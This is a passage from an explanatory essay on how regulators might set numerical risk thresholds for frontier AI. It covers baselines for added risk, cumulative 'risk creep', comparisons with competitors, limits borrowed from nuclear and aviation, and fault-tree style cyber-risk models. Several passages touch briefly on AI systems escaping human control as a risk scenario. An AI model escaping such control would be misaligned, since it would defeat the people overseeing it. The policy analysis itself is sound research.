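Even that gentler curve differs from a cap on expected harm, because a system can reach the limit at several loss sizes at once. A system might have a 0.9% chance of a $10 billion loss, a 0.09% chance of a $100 billion loss and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion loss. It would stay within the curve at every size, but its expected loss would be $280 million, nearly three times that of A or B. A regulator who also wants to limit expected loss needs a second rule.

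Regulators often measure only deaths or dollars, and a steep curve is a crude way to allow for what those measures omit. In principle, a supporter of expected harm would be right to object to such a curve. If a trillion-dollar loss is more than a hundred times as bad as a ten-billion-dollar one, perhaps because it would bankrupt insurers and cut off food supplies, the regulator should count those consequences as part of the harm. Adding a penalty for size afterwards would count them twice.

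### Points and percentages

An increase in risk from 2% to 2.5% is half a percentage point in absolute terms and 25% in relative terms. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to express added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% relative rise would mean far more extra deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks. A 25% cap on relative increases would allow a model to add five percentage points to a danger that already had a 20% chance, but only 0.0025 points to one that had a 0.01% chance.

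Relative caps also allow larger absolute increases as the risk grows. If ten releases each raise the risk by 25%, the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack climbs from 2% to almost 19%. If each release instead adds 0.5 percentage points, the chance reaches 7%.

### What the model is compared with

The running example began with a 2% chance "without the model", but it didn't specify which other AI systems exist in that world. There might be no modern AI, or every model released so far. Koessler and colleagues say that for many risks the right baseline is unclear, including whether it should contain the company's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors.

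Suppose other companies' models have already raised the yearly chance from 2% to 4%, and a new model would raise it to 4.4%. The new model passes if the regulator compares the risk after its release with the risk just before, since the increase is only 0.4 percentage points. If the regulator instead uses a world without modern AI as the baseline, the increase is 2.4 points and the model fails.

Researchers who build risk models tend to start from a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in each scenario without large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and then adds them. This shows how language models as a group change the risk. The cybersecurity models mentioned earlier similarly estimate what happens when every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. Neither figure measures how much risk one company's next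 release would add.

The no-AI baseline also doesn't work for some dangers. AI systems cannot escape human control in a world without AI, so according to the methodology, loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense. For those scenarios, the added risk from AI is the total risk.

Other assessors use a past date as the baseline. In Anthropic's current policy, a threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons compares what a team could do using the model with what it could do in a world with "only the best AI models as of 2023". Still others compare a model with its predecessor, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. That comparison is convenient because evaluators can give both models the same tests, but it would let a developer split an upgrade that adds 1.2 points into three releases of 0.4, each within the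 cap.

Today's models and tools are probably the most contested baseline. The case for using them grew out of the debate over open weights. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out a framework for comparing the risk from open models with the risk from closed models and non-AI sources, as Ziosi and colleagues recount. By this reasoning, a model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little risk if anyone can find the same advice with a search engine. Blocking the model would sacrifice its benefits and prevent almost no crime. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still argues this way in 2026, though it criticizes most evaluations for not systematically comparing models with the alternatives.

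The Frontier Model Forum adds two objections to fixing the baseline at a past date. A careful developer that kept to the 2023 standard could fall behind if others used weaker safeguards, and dangers change for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals find a new way to launder money and the yearly chance of a large attack rises by one percentage point, to 3%, it would be unfair to hold AI developers responsible for the increase.

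The regulator can answer the objection about changing dangers by comparing today's risk with what it would be today had AI stopped improving in 2023, rather than with the risk people faced in 2023. In the money-laundering case, the baseline would rise to 3% along with the danger. But the risk in that imagined world becomes harder to estimate as the years pass.

### How small additions accumulate

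If ten developers each release a model that adds 0.4 points, and each model helps criminals whom the others don't reach, every developer stays under the cap of 0.5, but the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack rises from 2% to about 6%. (Simple addition gives 6%, and treating the ten as independent causes gives 5.9%.) If assessors reset the baseline before each release, no assessment shows that the risk has tripled, because each developer reports only the 0.4 points its own model adds. The tenth developer, for example, compares 6% with 5.6%.

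*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* criticizes measuring added risk against a "post-AI" baseline, one that includes the most dangerous models already available, because each new model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep". The paper also reviews developers' safety policies, several of them written by Forum members, and finds that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

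*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. If the risk each release adds is capped in percentage points, risk grows only linearly, as long as the number of releases per year stays the same. Growth becomes exponential if developers judge each increase as a share of the current risk, or if the number of releases per year grows exponentially. The paper particularly opposes letting developers justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope".

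A fixed baseline solves this problem only in some cases. The result depends largely on whether the assessor adds only the new model to the world of 2023 or every model released since then. The table shows the 0.5-point cap applied to the ten developers, and then to one developer that releases ten upgrades, each replacing the last and adding another 0.4 points.

| What the assessor compares | Ten developers, one model each | One developer, ten upgrades |
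|---|---|---|
| The world just before and just after the release | All ten pass | All ten pass |
| The world with 2023's AI, with and without the new model | All ten pass | Only the first passes |
| The world with 2023's AI and the world with every model since | Only the first passes | Only the first passes |

Whenever all ten pass, the total risk is about 6%. Measuring the risk when each model is added by itself to the world of 2023 catches the upgrades, because the second one is already 0.8 points above the baseline, but it misses the ten developers' models, which are each only 0.4 points above it. Anthropic's weapons threshold uses this kind of comparison, so it guards against gradual increases in one model's capabilities but not against growth in the number of models that have them.

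Counting every model since 2023 catches both, but it also blocks the second developer from releasing a model no more dangerous than the first developer's, which the second would reasonably call unfair.

Other industries use moving baselines without the same trouble. The European transport principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. It allows no increase in risk, and a new train often replaces an old one. A new AI model, by contrast, is usually added to the models already in use, and if its weights are open, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

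### When the baseline is a competitor

Some companies' policies allow them to use weaker safeguards if a rival has already released a similar model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to added risk relative to competitors' models.

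OpenAI attached the most conditions to relaxing its safeguards. It could do so if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, but only if it judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change, and remained more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said it might adjust a model's security if public models with similar abilities had weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the company's score for risk tolerance because its framework allowed comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

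The idea makes some sense. Suppose removing all of a model's safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack from 2% to 3.2%. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and the chance rises to 3.2% anyway. If the first developer now removes its own safeguards, the chance rises only to 3.4%, because most of the criminals who want this help already have it. The developer adds 0.2 percentage points, which is well within the cap.

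But the rival can use the same argument. Withdrawing the rival's model would lower the chance by only 0.2 points if the first developer's unguarded model stayed available. Each company can truthfully report that it adds 0.2 points, though together they have added 1.4.

This is a known weakness of the but-for test. Williams and colleagues compare it to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without its mine. Some courts drop the but-for test in such cases and hold every company liable. Meta's 2025 framework applied the test literally. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model", so two interchangeable models could each escape the label because the other existed.

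Even the 0.2-point figure may be too low, because it depends on criminals knowing about the rival's model and being able to switch to it easily, and Williams and colleagues doubt both. Criminals may stick with a famous model because they don't know that an obscure one would help them more, and an open model can be awkward to set up. Criminals may also get more help from two models with different strengths than from either one alone. A company also often cannot see what safeguards its rivals use, and it has a commercial interest in judging those safeguards to be weak.

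For other dangers, the argument barely applies. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second chatbot that does the same harms additional users. If each of two poorly controlled systems has a 1% chance of escaping human control, having both roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, even if they never interact.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects added risk as a standard because it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The post argues that, with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share of the total risk should be at least a tenth. A reply gives the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. Two of them together have a 96% chance of causing one, and all three have a 99.2% chance, so the last developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The example corrects the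 post's arithmetic but strengthens its complaint, because an extremely dangerous developer appears to add very little risk when the others are just as dangerous.

The problem gets worse if the baseline includes models that companies *expect* their rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, since its own addition to the risk would then be small. The current version still allows such arguments, with conditions. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is limited. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must publish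 what it knows about those competitors' models and safeguards. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the decision.

These rules make it harder to hide a rise to 6% that comes from ten additions of 0.4 percentage points, but they don't prevent it. The policy also doesn't define how much industry-wide risk counts as "high".

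Anthropic argues that it cannot solve the problem alone, because total risk depends on every developer. In the ten-developer example, if one developer holds back its model, the risk reaches 5.6% instead of 6%. A company may still decide that holding back is worthwhile. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

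### Capping the total

The mildest remedy is disclosure. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as those currently common in the industry, and share enough information for others to check. This commitment would discourage any one company from lowering industry standards, but it would not have prevented the increase in risk in the example of the ten developers, who could all have had equally good safeguards and still tripled the risk.

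A shared total would limit the combined risk from all developers. The regulator could keep the cap of 0.5 points per release and add a second rule that AI must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack above 4%. The first five developers would use up the allowance. The sixth would have to wait, improve its safeguards until it added almost no risk, or pay one of the others to reduce its risk.

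*CENTRY* proposes a "risk budget" of this kind that limits how much each component of a single AI system may contribute. Dividing a budget among companies is harder because the regulator doesn't know how many will enter the market. If it knew there would be ten, it could give each 0.2 points. A company that publishes its model's weights also uses up its share permanently, because it cannot withdraw the model later to make room for a better one.

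The companies' separate contributions may not sum to their joint contribution. In the case of the two unguarded models, the separate contributions were 0.2 points each, but the joint contribution was 1.4. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing such a total, averages what each party adds over every possible order of arrival. Whichever company releases first adds 1.2 points and whichever releases second adds 0.2, so each is responsible for 0.7. By that measure both companies exceed the cap of 0.5, though each passed when it took the other's model as given.

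## How the acceptable level is chosen

The cap of 0.5 percentage points is an invented figure, and a regulator would have to justify a real one. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries usually choose a number by looking at risks people already take, by copying another industry or country, or, more rarely, by weighing costs against benefits. None of these methods gives a single right answer. Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues surveyed safety limits for the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), and they point out that the mathematical models used to calculate a risk cannot determine whether it is acceptable.

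### Risks people already accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring the acceptable level of risk from people's behaviour. Starr reasoned that a society that has lived with an activity for decades, and knows roughly how many people it kills, has probably struck a balance between danger and benefit that can guide decisions about newer technologies. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money people spent on an activity or earned from it. For the same benefit, people seemed to tolerate about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from ones they could hardly avoid, such as using the electricity supply. The tolerated risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people could tolerate eight times the danger from an activity twice as valuable.

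Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues replied with a survey in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Members of a civic organisation in Oregon and their spouses rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and judged most of them too dangerous as they stood. So what people tolerated was a poor guide to what they found acceptable. In a later book, *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued that people accept options that carry risks, rather than the risks themselves. A commuter may drive to work on a deadly road only because no train goes there.

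Regulators use the method anyway. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considered everyday risks such as driving when it explained its approach to nuclear power in 1992. Koessler and colleagues report that under current British nuclear limits, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The upper figure is close to the average Briton's yearly risk of dying on the roads at the time of the 1992 document.

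The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained more of its reasoning. It began in 1983 with two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, chiefly coal. To turn the individual goal into a number, the Commission defined "no significant risk" as 0.1% of the risk of sudden death that Americans already faced from other accidents. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. The accident rate came from records, but the 0.1% was a judgement, and choosing 1% instead would have made the limit ten times as high.

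The same limit would be far looser for AI, because it caps the risk to each person rather than the total, and AI can affect many more people. If 2,000 people live within a mile of a nuclear plant and each faces the maximum risk of 1 in 2 million a year, the average is one death every thousand years. If a chatbot exposed all 8 billion people in the world to the same risk, the average would be 4,000 deaths a year, and the chatbot would still comply with the limit.

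### Copying another industry's limit

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators reviewed the limits in use elsewhere and copied them. That may be why so many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year.

The best-known threshold comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration says that any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. European guidance on the equivalent rule, AMC 25.1309, explains the figure. Records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators did not want new aircraft to do worse, so they took that rate as the limit. They assumed, "arbitrarily" by their own account, that an aircraft has about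 a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the limit equally among them.

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours applies to each type of failure. It is based on the accident record, an analysis of what caused past accidents, and a guess at how many ways an aircraft can fail. AI developers have no comparable record, and no complete list of a model's dangerous failures and uses over which to divide a total allowable risk. They also have no obvious equivalent of the flight-hour. If people had a billion conversations a day with a model, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow about one catastrophe a day.

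Limits for accidents that kill many people vary far more than limits on the risk to an individual. The Federal Railroad Administration survey lists several as formulas that give the highest yearly frequency regulators will tolerate for accidents killing N or more people.

| Where the limit applies | Formula | Limit for 1,000 deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | 0.1/N | 1 in 10,000 |
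| Hong Kong, hazardous installations | 0.001/N | 1 in a million |
| US standard for liquefied natural gas plants | 0.001/N | 1 in a million |
| Belgium, industrial installations | 0.01/N² | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands, industrial installations | 0.001/N² | 1 in a billion |
| Switzerland, installations and sections of road tunnel | 0.001/N² | 1 in a billion |

The British limit is 100,000 times as lenient as the Swiss one. Several of these regulators also publish a lower threshold, below which they regard the risk as negligible. For 1,000 deaths, that threshold is 1 in 10 million in Britain and 1 in 100 billion in Switzerland.

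Some of the gap comes from what each regulator counts. The British limit covers a whole community near a road, railway or port, while the Swiss one applies separately to every installation and every 100 metres of tunnel. A country with 100 kilometres of road tunnel has 1,000 such sections. If each used its full allowance, the total would be 1 in a million, which narrows the gap from a factor of 100,000 to 100. The rest reflects how much more weight a regulator gives to one accident with 1,000 deaths than to 1,000 accidents with one death each. The Swiss, Dutch and Belgian formulas divide by N² instead of N, where N is the number of deaths, so their curves are steeper.

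*Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015) compared shipping with seven other fields, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare. The fields differed in the kinds of limit they used, the principles behind those limits and the values they set. Anyone who wants to copy a limit for AI can therefore choose which industry to take it from, and a company could pick the most lenient.

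The formulas also fail at the scale of the worst harms people fear from AI. Extended to the death of all 8 billion people, the British formula would permit extinction once in 80 billion years, the American gas standard once in 8 trillion years, and the Swiss formula once in about 64 billion trillion years. Nobody designed these curves for such events. Hong Kong and Belgium stop theirs at 1,000 deaths and treat anything larger as unacceptable at any frequency. According to the railroad survey, a frequency of exactly zero may be difficult to prove.

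### Weighing costs against benefits

Koessler and colleagues found few regulators that had chosen a level by systematic cost-benefit analysis, and name shipping as the notable exception.

Maritime regulators judge safety measures by putting a monetary value on preventing a death. Suppose better watertight doors cost $5 million over the life of a ship and would prevent one death on average. The maritime criteria that Spouge and Skjong reviewed used a value of $3 million, so the doors would not be worth fitting. Spouge and Skjong's updated value of about $7 million would justify them. If regulators require every measure that costs less than the chosen value per death prevented, the acceptable risk is whatever remains afterwards, which can be high if safety measures are expensive.

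To judge a ship's total risk, maritime regulators also needed to know how much danger a given benefit could justify. Although maritime regulation is the leading example of cost-benefit analysis, regulators took this key number from aviation, because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record. They compared aviation deaths with airlines' revenue, which they used to measure the industry's benefits, and applied the resulting ratio to ships.

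Revenue would be a strange basis for setting AI risk thresholds. If the ratio were one death for every $1 billion of revenue (an invented figure), a company earning $50 billion a year from its models would be allowed to cause 50 deaths a year, and could raise its allowance by raising its prices. A developer that gave away an equally useful model would have no allowance. Koessler and colleagues also note that many of AI's possible benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never appear in anyone's revenue.

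A regulator could instead estimate the benefit directly. Suppose a new model would be worth $2 billion a year to society. Adding 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack costs $5 million a year on average, so if this were the only danger, the cap of 0.5 points would be far too strict. For a $1 trillion attack, the same increase costs $5 billion a year on average, so the benefit would justify adding at most 0.2 points.

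But the benefit needs a baseline too. If a rival's existing model already provides 95% of the $2 billion benefit, releasing the new one adds only $100 million, and the limit on the added probability of the trillion-dollar attack falls to 0.01 percentage points. A developer that takes rival models into account when estimating added risk, but ignores them when estimating benefits, will make almost any release look worthwhile.

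Some safety regulators avoid the method altogether. The Federal Railroad Administration survey rejects it for trains carrying natural gas, partly because it puts a price on human life and partly because a change in the economy could make an approved activity unacceptable. The price of computing power can change a lot in a year, so an AI risk limit based on the cost of safeguards would need frequent revision.

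### What carries over to AI

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed thresholds with AI developers, officials and researchers. The account of the meeting by the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants raised the familiar objection that frontier AI systems have no single purpose, and also pointed out that the systems are new and constantly changing and that there is little data on past incidents. Engineers know what a reactor contains, where it stands and roughly what would happen if the cooling failed, but an AI developer may not know what its model will be doing next month, because customers connect it to new tools and find new uses for it.

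Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a good reason not to postpone the discussion, but a weaker reason to think that a good number is available yet. The Commission did not adopt its safety goals until 1983, about 25 years after the first American commercial plant opened and four years after the accident at Three Mile Island. By then engineers had many reactors to study, and reactor technology had changed much more slowly than frontier AI does.

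The summit's participants also warned against applying one standard to every danger when the evidence differs. Criminals already commit cybercrime on a huge scale, so regulators can measure the losses, whereas harm from AI systems acting autonomously is much newer. The participants worried about groupthink too, because even carefully chosen limits for the dangers developers usually list would not cover a danger that nobody had listed.

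Another difference is who takes the risk and who gains from it. International maritime guidelines suggest a maximum yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a ship's crew but 1 in 10,000 for people ashore, who neither earn wages from the voyage nor chose to go on it. Most of the people whom a misused AI model could harm are in the same position as the people ashore. A patient whose hospital loses its records to a ransomware gang may never have used a chatbot, while the profits from the model go to a company in another country. By Starr's reasoning, the limit for AI should be closer to the strict one for the electricity supply than to the lenient one for skiing.

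The nuclear regulators' other goal, that a technology should be no more dangerous than its competitors, is hard to apply to AI. Coal was a natural comparison for nuclear power because both produce electricity. The nearest competitor to an AI system that writes software, tutors children and designs drugs is a large number of people doing the same work more slowly, rather than another technology.

### Numbers proposed for AI

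Experts have been more willing to endorse thresholds than to propose specific ones. Schuett and colleagues say it is unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests that developers start with partly quantitative thresholds, which describe severity in words, as a scenario, and assign the scenario a numerical probability.

Laws in California and New York require developers to address catastrophic risks, which they define by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The laws set no maximum acceptable probability for such an event. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses their definition of catastrophic risk as a benchmark.

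Anterola and colleagues try to infer an acceptable level of risk from the capability thresholds that companies already use. Their method estimates how much extra harm a model at the threshold would cause in a year, given the number of attacks, their chance of success, the damage from each, and whether the public can download the model. For cybercrime, they start from an estimated $500 billion of damage a year without AI, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 1% increase could mean anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion. They describe their other inputs as illustrative, and found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any numerical estimate.

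This applies Starr's method to AI companies instead of the public. It could reveal that one company's threshold allows ten times as much expected damage as another's, which would help a regulator set a common minimum. It cannot show that either amount is acceptable, because the companies chose the thresholds but other people would suffer the damage.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has asked for a much stricter limit on the risk of losing human control over AI. Commenting on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025, he wanted proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". If loss of control killed everyone, that limit would allow an average of 80 deaths a year. The nuclear limits in the Federal Railroad Administration survey are looser. The American objective for damage to a reactor's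 core is 1 in 10,000 a year, and Finland and France set a legal limit of 1 in 100,000. Losing control of AI could be vastly worse than damaging a reactor, so there is a good case for a lower number, but nuclear practice isn't a source for it.

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Citing this precedent in 2025, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate their own "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. Tegmark was asking for an estimate more than proposing a limit. Compton's figure was a limit, but it is a poor model of how to set one because a handful of people chose it in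 secret on behalf of everyone else.

A proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, is at the lenient end. According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the group's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. That comes to about 11% per company over a year, or 11 million times Russell's limit.

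Russell asks how safe a technology should be before anyone may build it, while the AI Futures Project asks how much a government could reduce the danger if development continues and a foreign rival is close behind. In the project's worked example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if companies go at full speed. Someone can prefer a cap of 1% a month to that and still think the capped risk is outrageous. Fischhoff and colleagues would say that this person has accepted the cap as an option without accepting the risk that comes with it.

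Gan's economic model shows how the rival limits the choice. It uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, under which the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the cap unless safety research made it safer. That research would take at least 17 months, even with all of a company's computing power. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the company can delay it by at most another 12 because of the rival, so the cap is attainable if safety research is productive enough. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is unattainable in that time, because even if the company spent all 30 months on safety research and none on building the model, the danger would fall only about 1,200-fold under the same assumptions, to roughly 0.2% a month. A government that held these beliefs and wanted to meet Russell's limit would have to give up the deadline, perhaps by reaching an agreement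 with the rival.

Risk accumulates under a monthly cap, as it does under a yearly one. Gan's cap is equivalent to 1.6% a month for each of three companies. If all three stayed at the cap for the full 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. In the simulations the total is much lower, about 8% under one policy that meets both the cap and the deadline, because the risk stays well below the cap for most of the period. A regulator concerned about the total risk would do better to limit it directly.

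### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones uses the benefits of AI to derive an acceptable risk of extinction. In a simple version of the model, people decide how many years to run a powerful AI system. Each year of running it permanently raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

To compare these, Jones needs the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Suppose it is 6, meaning that living through a year is worth six times what a person consumes in it. Running the system for one more year gains 0.10 years' worth of consumption in every future year. It also costs a 1% chance of losing each of those years, which is worth 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. The gain is larger, so people should run it. The general rule is to continue as long as

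g > δ × v,

where g is the yearly growth from AI, δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life. The acceptable risk is therefore g/v, or about 1.7% a year with these numbers. If the system carried a 2% risk, people should never switch it on.

As people grow richer, v rises, because another 10% of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

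| Satisfaction from each further doubling of consumption | Consumption when people stop | Years of running AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as from the last doubling | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| Half as much | 1.6 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 1.3 times | 2.4 | 2% |

The technology is the same in all three rows. The acceptable total risk falls from one in three to one in fifty because the assumption about how much people who are already rich benefit from more wealth changes, and no test of an AI system can resolve which assumption is right.

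The prospect of longer lives raises the acceptable risk even more. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises Jones's finding that explosive growth outweighs the risk of extinction only if satisfaction behaves roughly as in the top row, or if people expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live and AI would extend that to 80. If that person cares only about the expected number of years, any chance of extinction below 50% is worth taking.

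A 2025 paper by Jones estimates that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP every year to reduce the danger, so Jones does not conclude that people should simply accept the danger. The simple model leaves out this option. It compares only running a dangerous system with not running one, but waiting to run a safer system may be better than either.

### Judgements that no method removes

Spouge and Skjong describe risk criteria as a way to translate numerical estimates, such as 1 in 10 million a year, into value judgements, such as "negligible". Participants at the Paris summit warned that the numbers can obscure how much judgement this involves. For example, a limit of 1 in a million looks like an engineering result even when someone chose it because it is a round number.

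One judgement is how much money a life is worth. Shipping's revision of this value from $3 million to $7 million could change which safety measures are required, even if the ships stay the same. Economists usually estimate the value from what people pay to reduce their own risk slightly, or from the extra wages they accept to take on slightly more, so it is higher in rich countries. Frontier AI could harm people anywhere in the world, and a regulator that used local values would count an attack on a hospital in Malawi as a smaller harm than the same attack in Norway. A single worldwide value avoids this disparity, though someone still has to choose it.

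Future generations matter most for irreversible harms. Suppose that delaying a model by a year costs everyone a tenth of one year's consumption and makes extinction slightly less likely. With Jones's value of 6, a person who counts only their own remaining 40 years should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.04 percentage points. Someone who also counts 10,000 years of later generations should accept it for a reduction of 0.00017 percentage points. The same consideration applies to the person hoping for 80 years instead of 40, because a 50% risk of extinction seems fair only if the people who would have lived later don't count.

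Spouge and Skjong note that regulators in Britain and the United States dislike the term "risk acceptance" because it implies that the people exposed have agreed to the risk. Some prefer "tolerable", which is more honest but doesn't obtain anyone's agreement. A sailor can decline a voyage, and someone who lives beside a reactor can at least try to move, but nobody can move away from an AI system that might cause a pandemic. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose a risk of death on people without their consent will object to a risk of 1% a month and, perhaps less urgently, to Russell's 1 in 100 million. Taken strictly, that view would also forbid driving past a pedestrian, so most people who hold it allow some risks, such as those that everyone imposes on everyone else and benefits from. Whether that exception covers frontier AI depends on how widely its benefits spread.

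Compensation can sometimes replace consent. A company could pay the victims of a cyberattack, and might behave more carefully if it had to pay them. But it could not compensate people who died in a pandemic, or anyone at all if humanity went extinct.

The last judgement is how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Suppose half the experts believe that a model adds nothing to the chance of a trillion-dollar attack, and the other half believe it adds 0.4 percentage points. The average is 0.2, exactly the added risk that the model's $2 billion of benefits would justify. A regulator that goes by the average could approve the model, while one that gives more weight to the worst plausible case would refuse. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety where the harm is grave and irreversible. If the optimistic experts were right, refusing would cost society $2 billion a year,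 including any benefit to people who were ill in the meantime.

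## How added risk is estimated

A regulator that caps a model's added risk at 0.5 percentage points needs an estimate of how much risk the model adds. No single test can measure that, so the estimate has to combine test results with figures on criminals, defences and damage.

Nuclear engineers have long handled a similar problem by breaking a possible disaster into smaller events, estimating a probability for each, and combining the results. Two techniques for doing this are fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree works forwards from one failure to its possible consequences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

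Two groups have adapted this approach to cyberattacks that use AI. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method and nine worked models in December 2025. Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity proposed a different kind of model in January 2026.

### Four numbers multiplied together

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out SaferAI's method, treats risk as the harm that follows from a particular chain of events. For cybercrime the formula is

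yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The figures below are invented, and show what happens when AI improves every part of a criminal business a little.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts by each, per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times |
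| Damage per success | $5 million | $6 million | 1.2 times |
| Yearly harm | $100 million | $324 million | 3.24 times |

No single factor rises by more than half, but the harm more than triples because the increases multiply.

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each step, because the attack fails if any step fails. In SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small firms, criminals have to get into the network, run their own software there, gain administrator privileges, spread to other machines and lock the victim's files. Without AI, the estimated chances of success at these steps are 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, which multiply to about 11%. If AI raised each chance by a tenth of its value, so that 60% became 66% and so on, the chance of completing all five would rise to almost 18%.

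Each of these figures assumes that the previous step has succeeded, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps. Some steps can also succeed in more than one way. If an attacker can try two independent methods, with chances A and B of working, the chance that at least one works is A + B − AB, so chances of 30% and 40% give 58%.

The formula produces an average yearly loss, so it suits a cap on expected harm. In the table, AI adds $224 million a year, which would break a cap of $100 million. The formula helps much less with the cap of 0.5 percentage points on the chance of a single billion-dollar attack. The criminals in the table succeed 20 times a year without AI and 54 times with it. If one success in 1,000 does at least $1 billion of damage, the yearly chance of such an attack rises from 2.0% to 5.3%, and that increase of 3.3 points is far more than the cap allows. If one success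 in 10,000 does that much damage, the chance rises by only about 0.3 points and the model stays within the cap. Both rates are compatible with the average damage in the table.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's application of the method, acknowledges this gap. It suggests modelling rare, extreme losses separately, since experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average. It also notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a given amount.

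### From scenarios to an estimate

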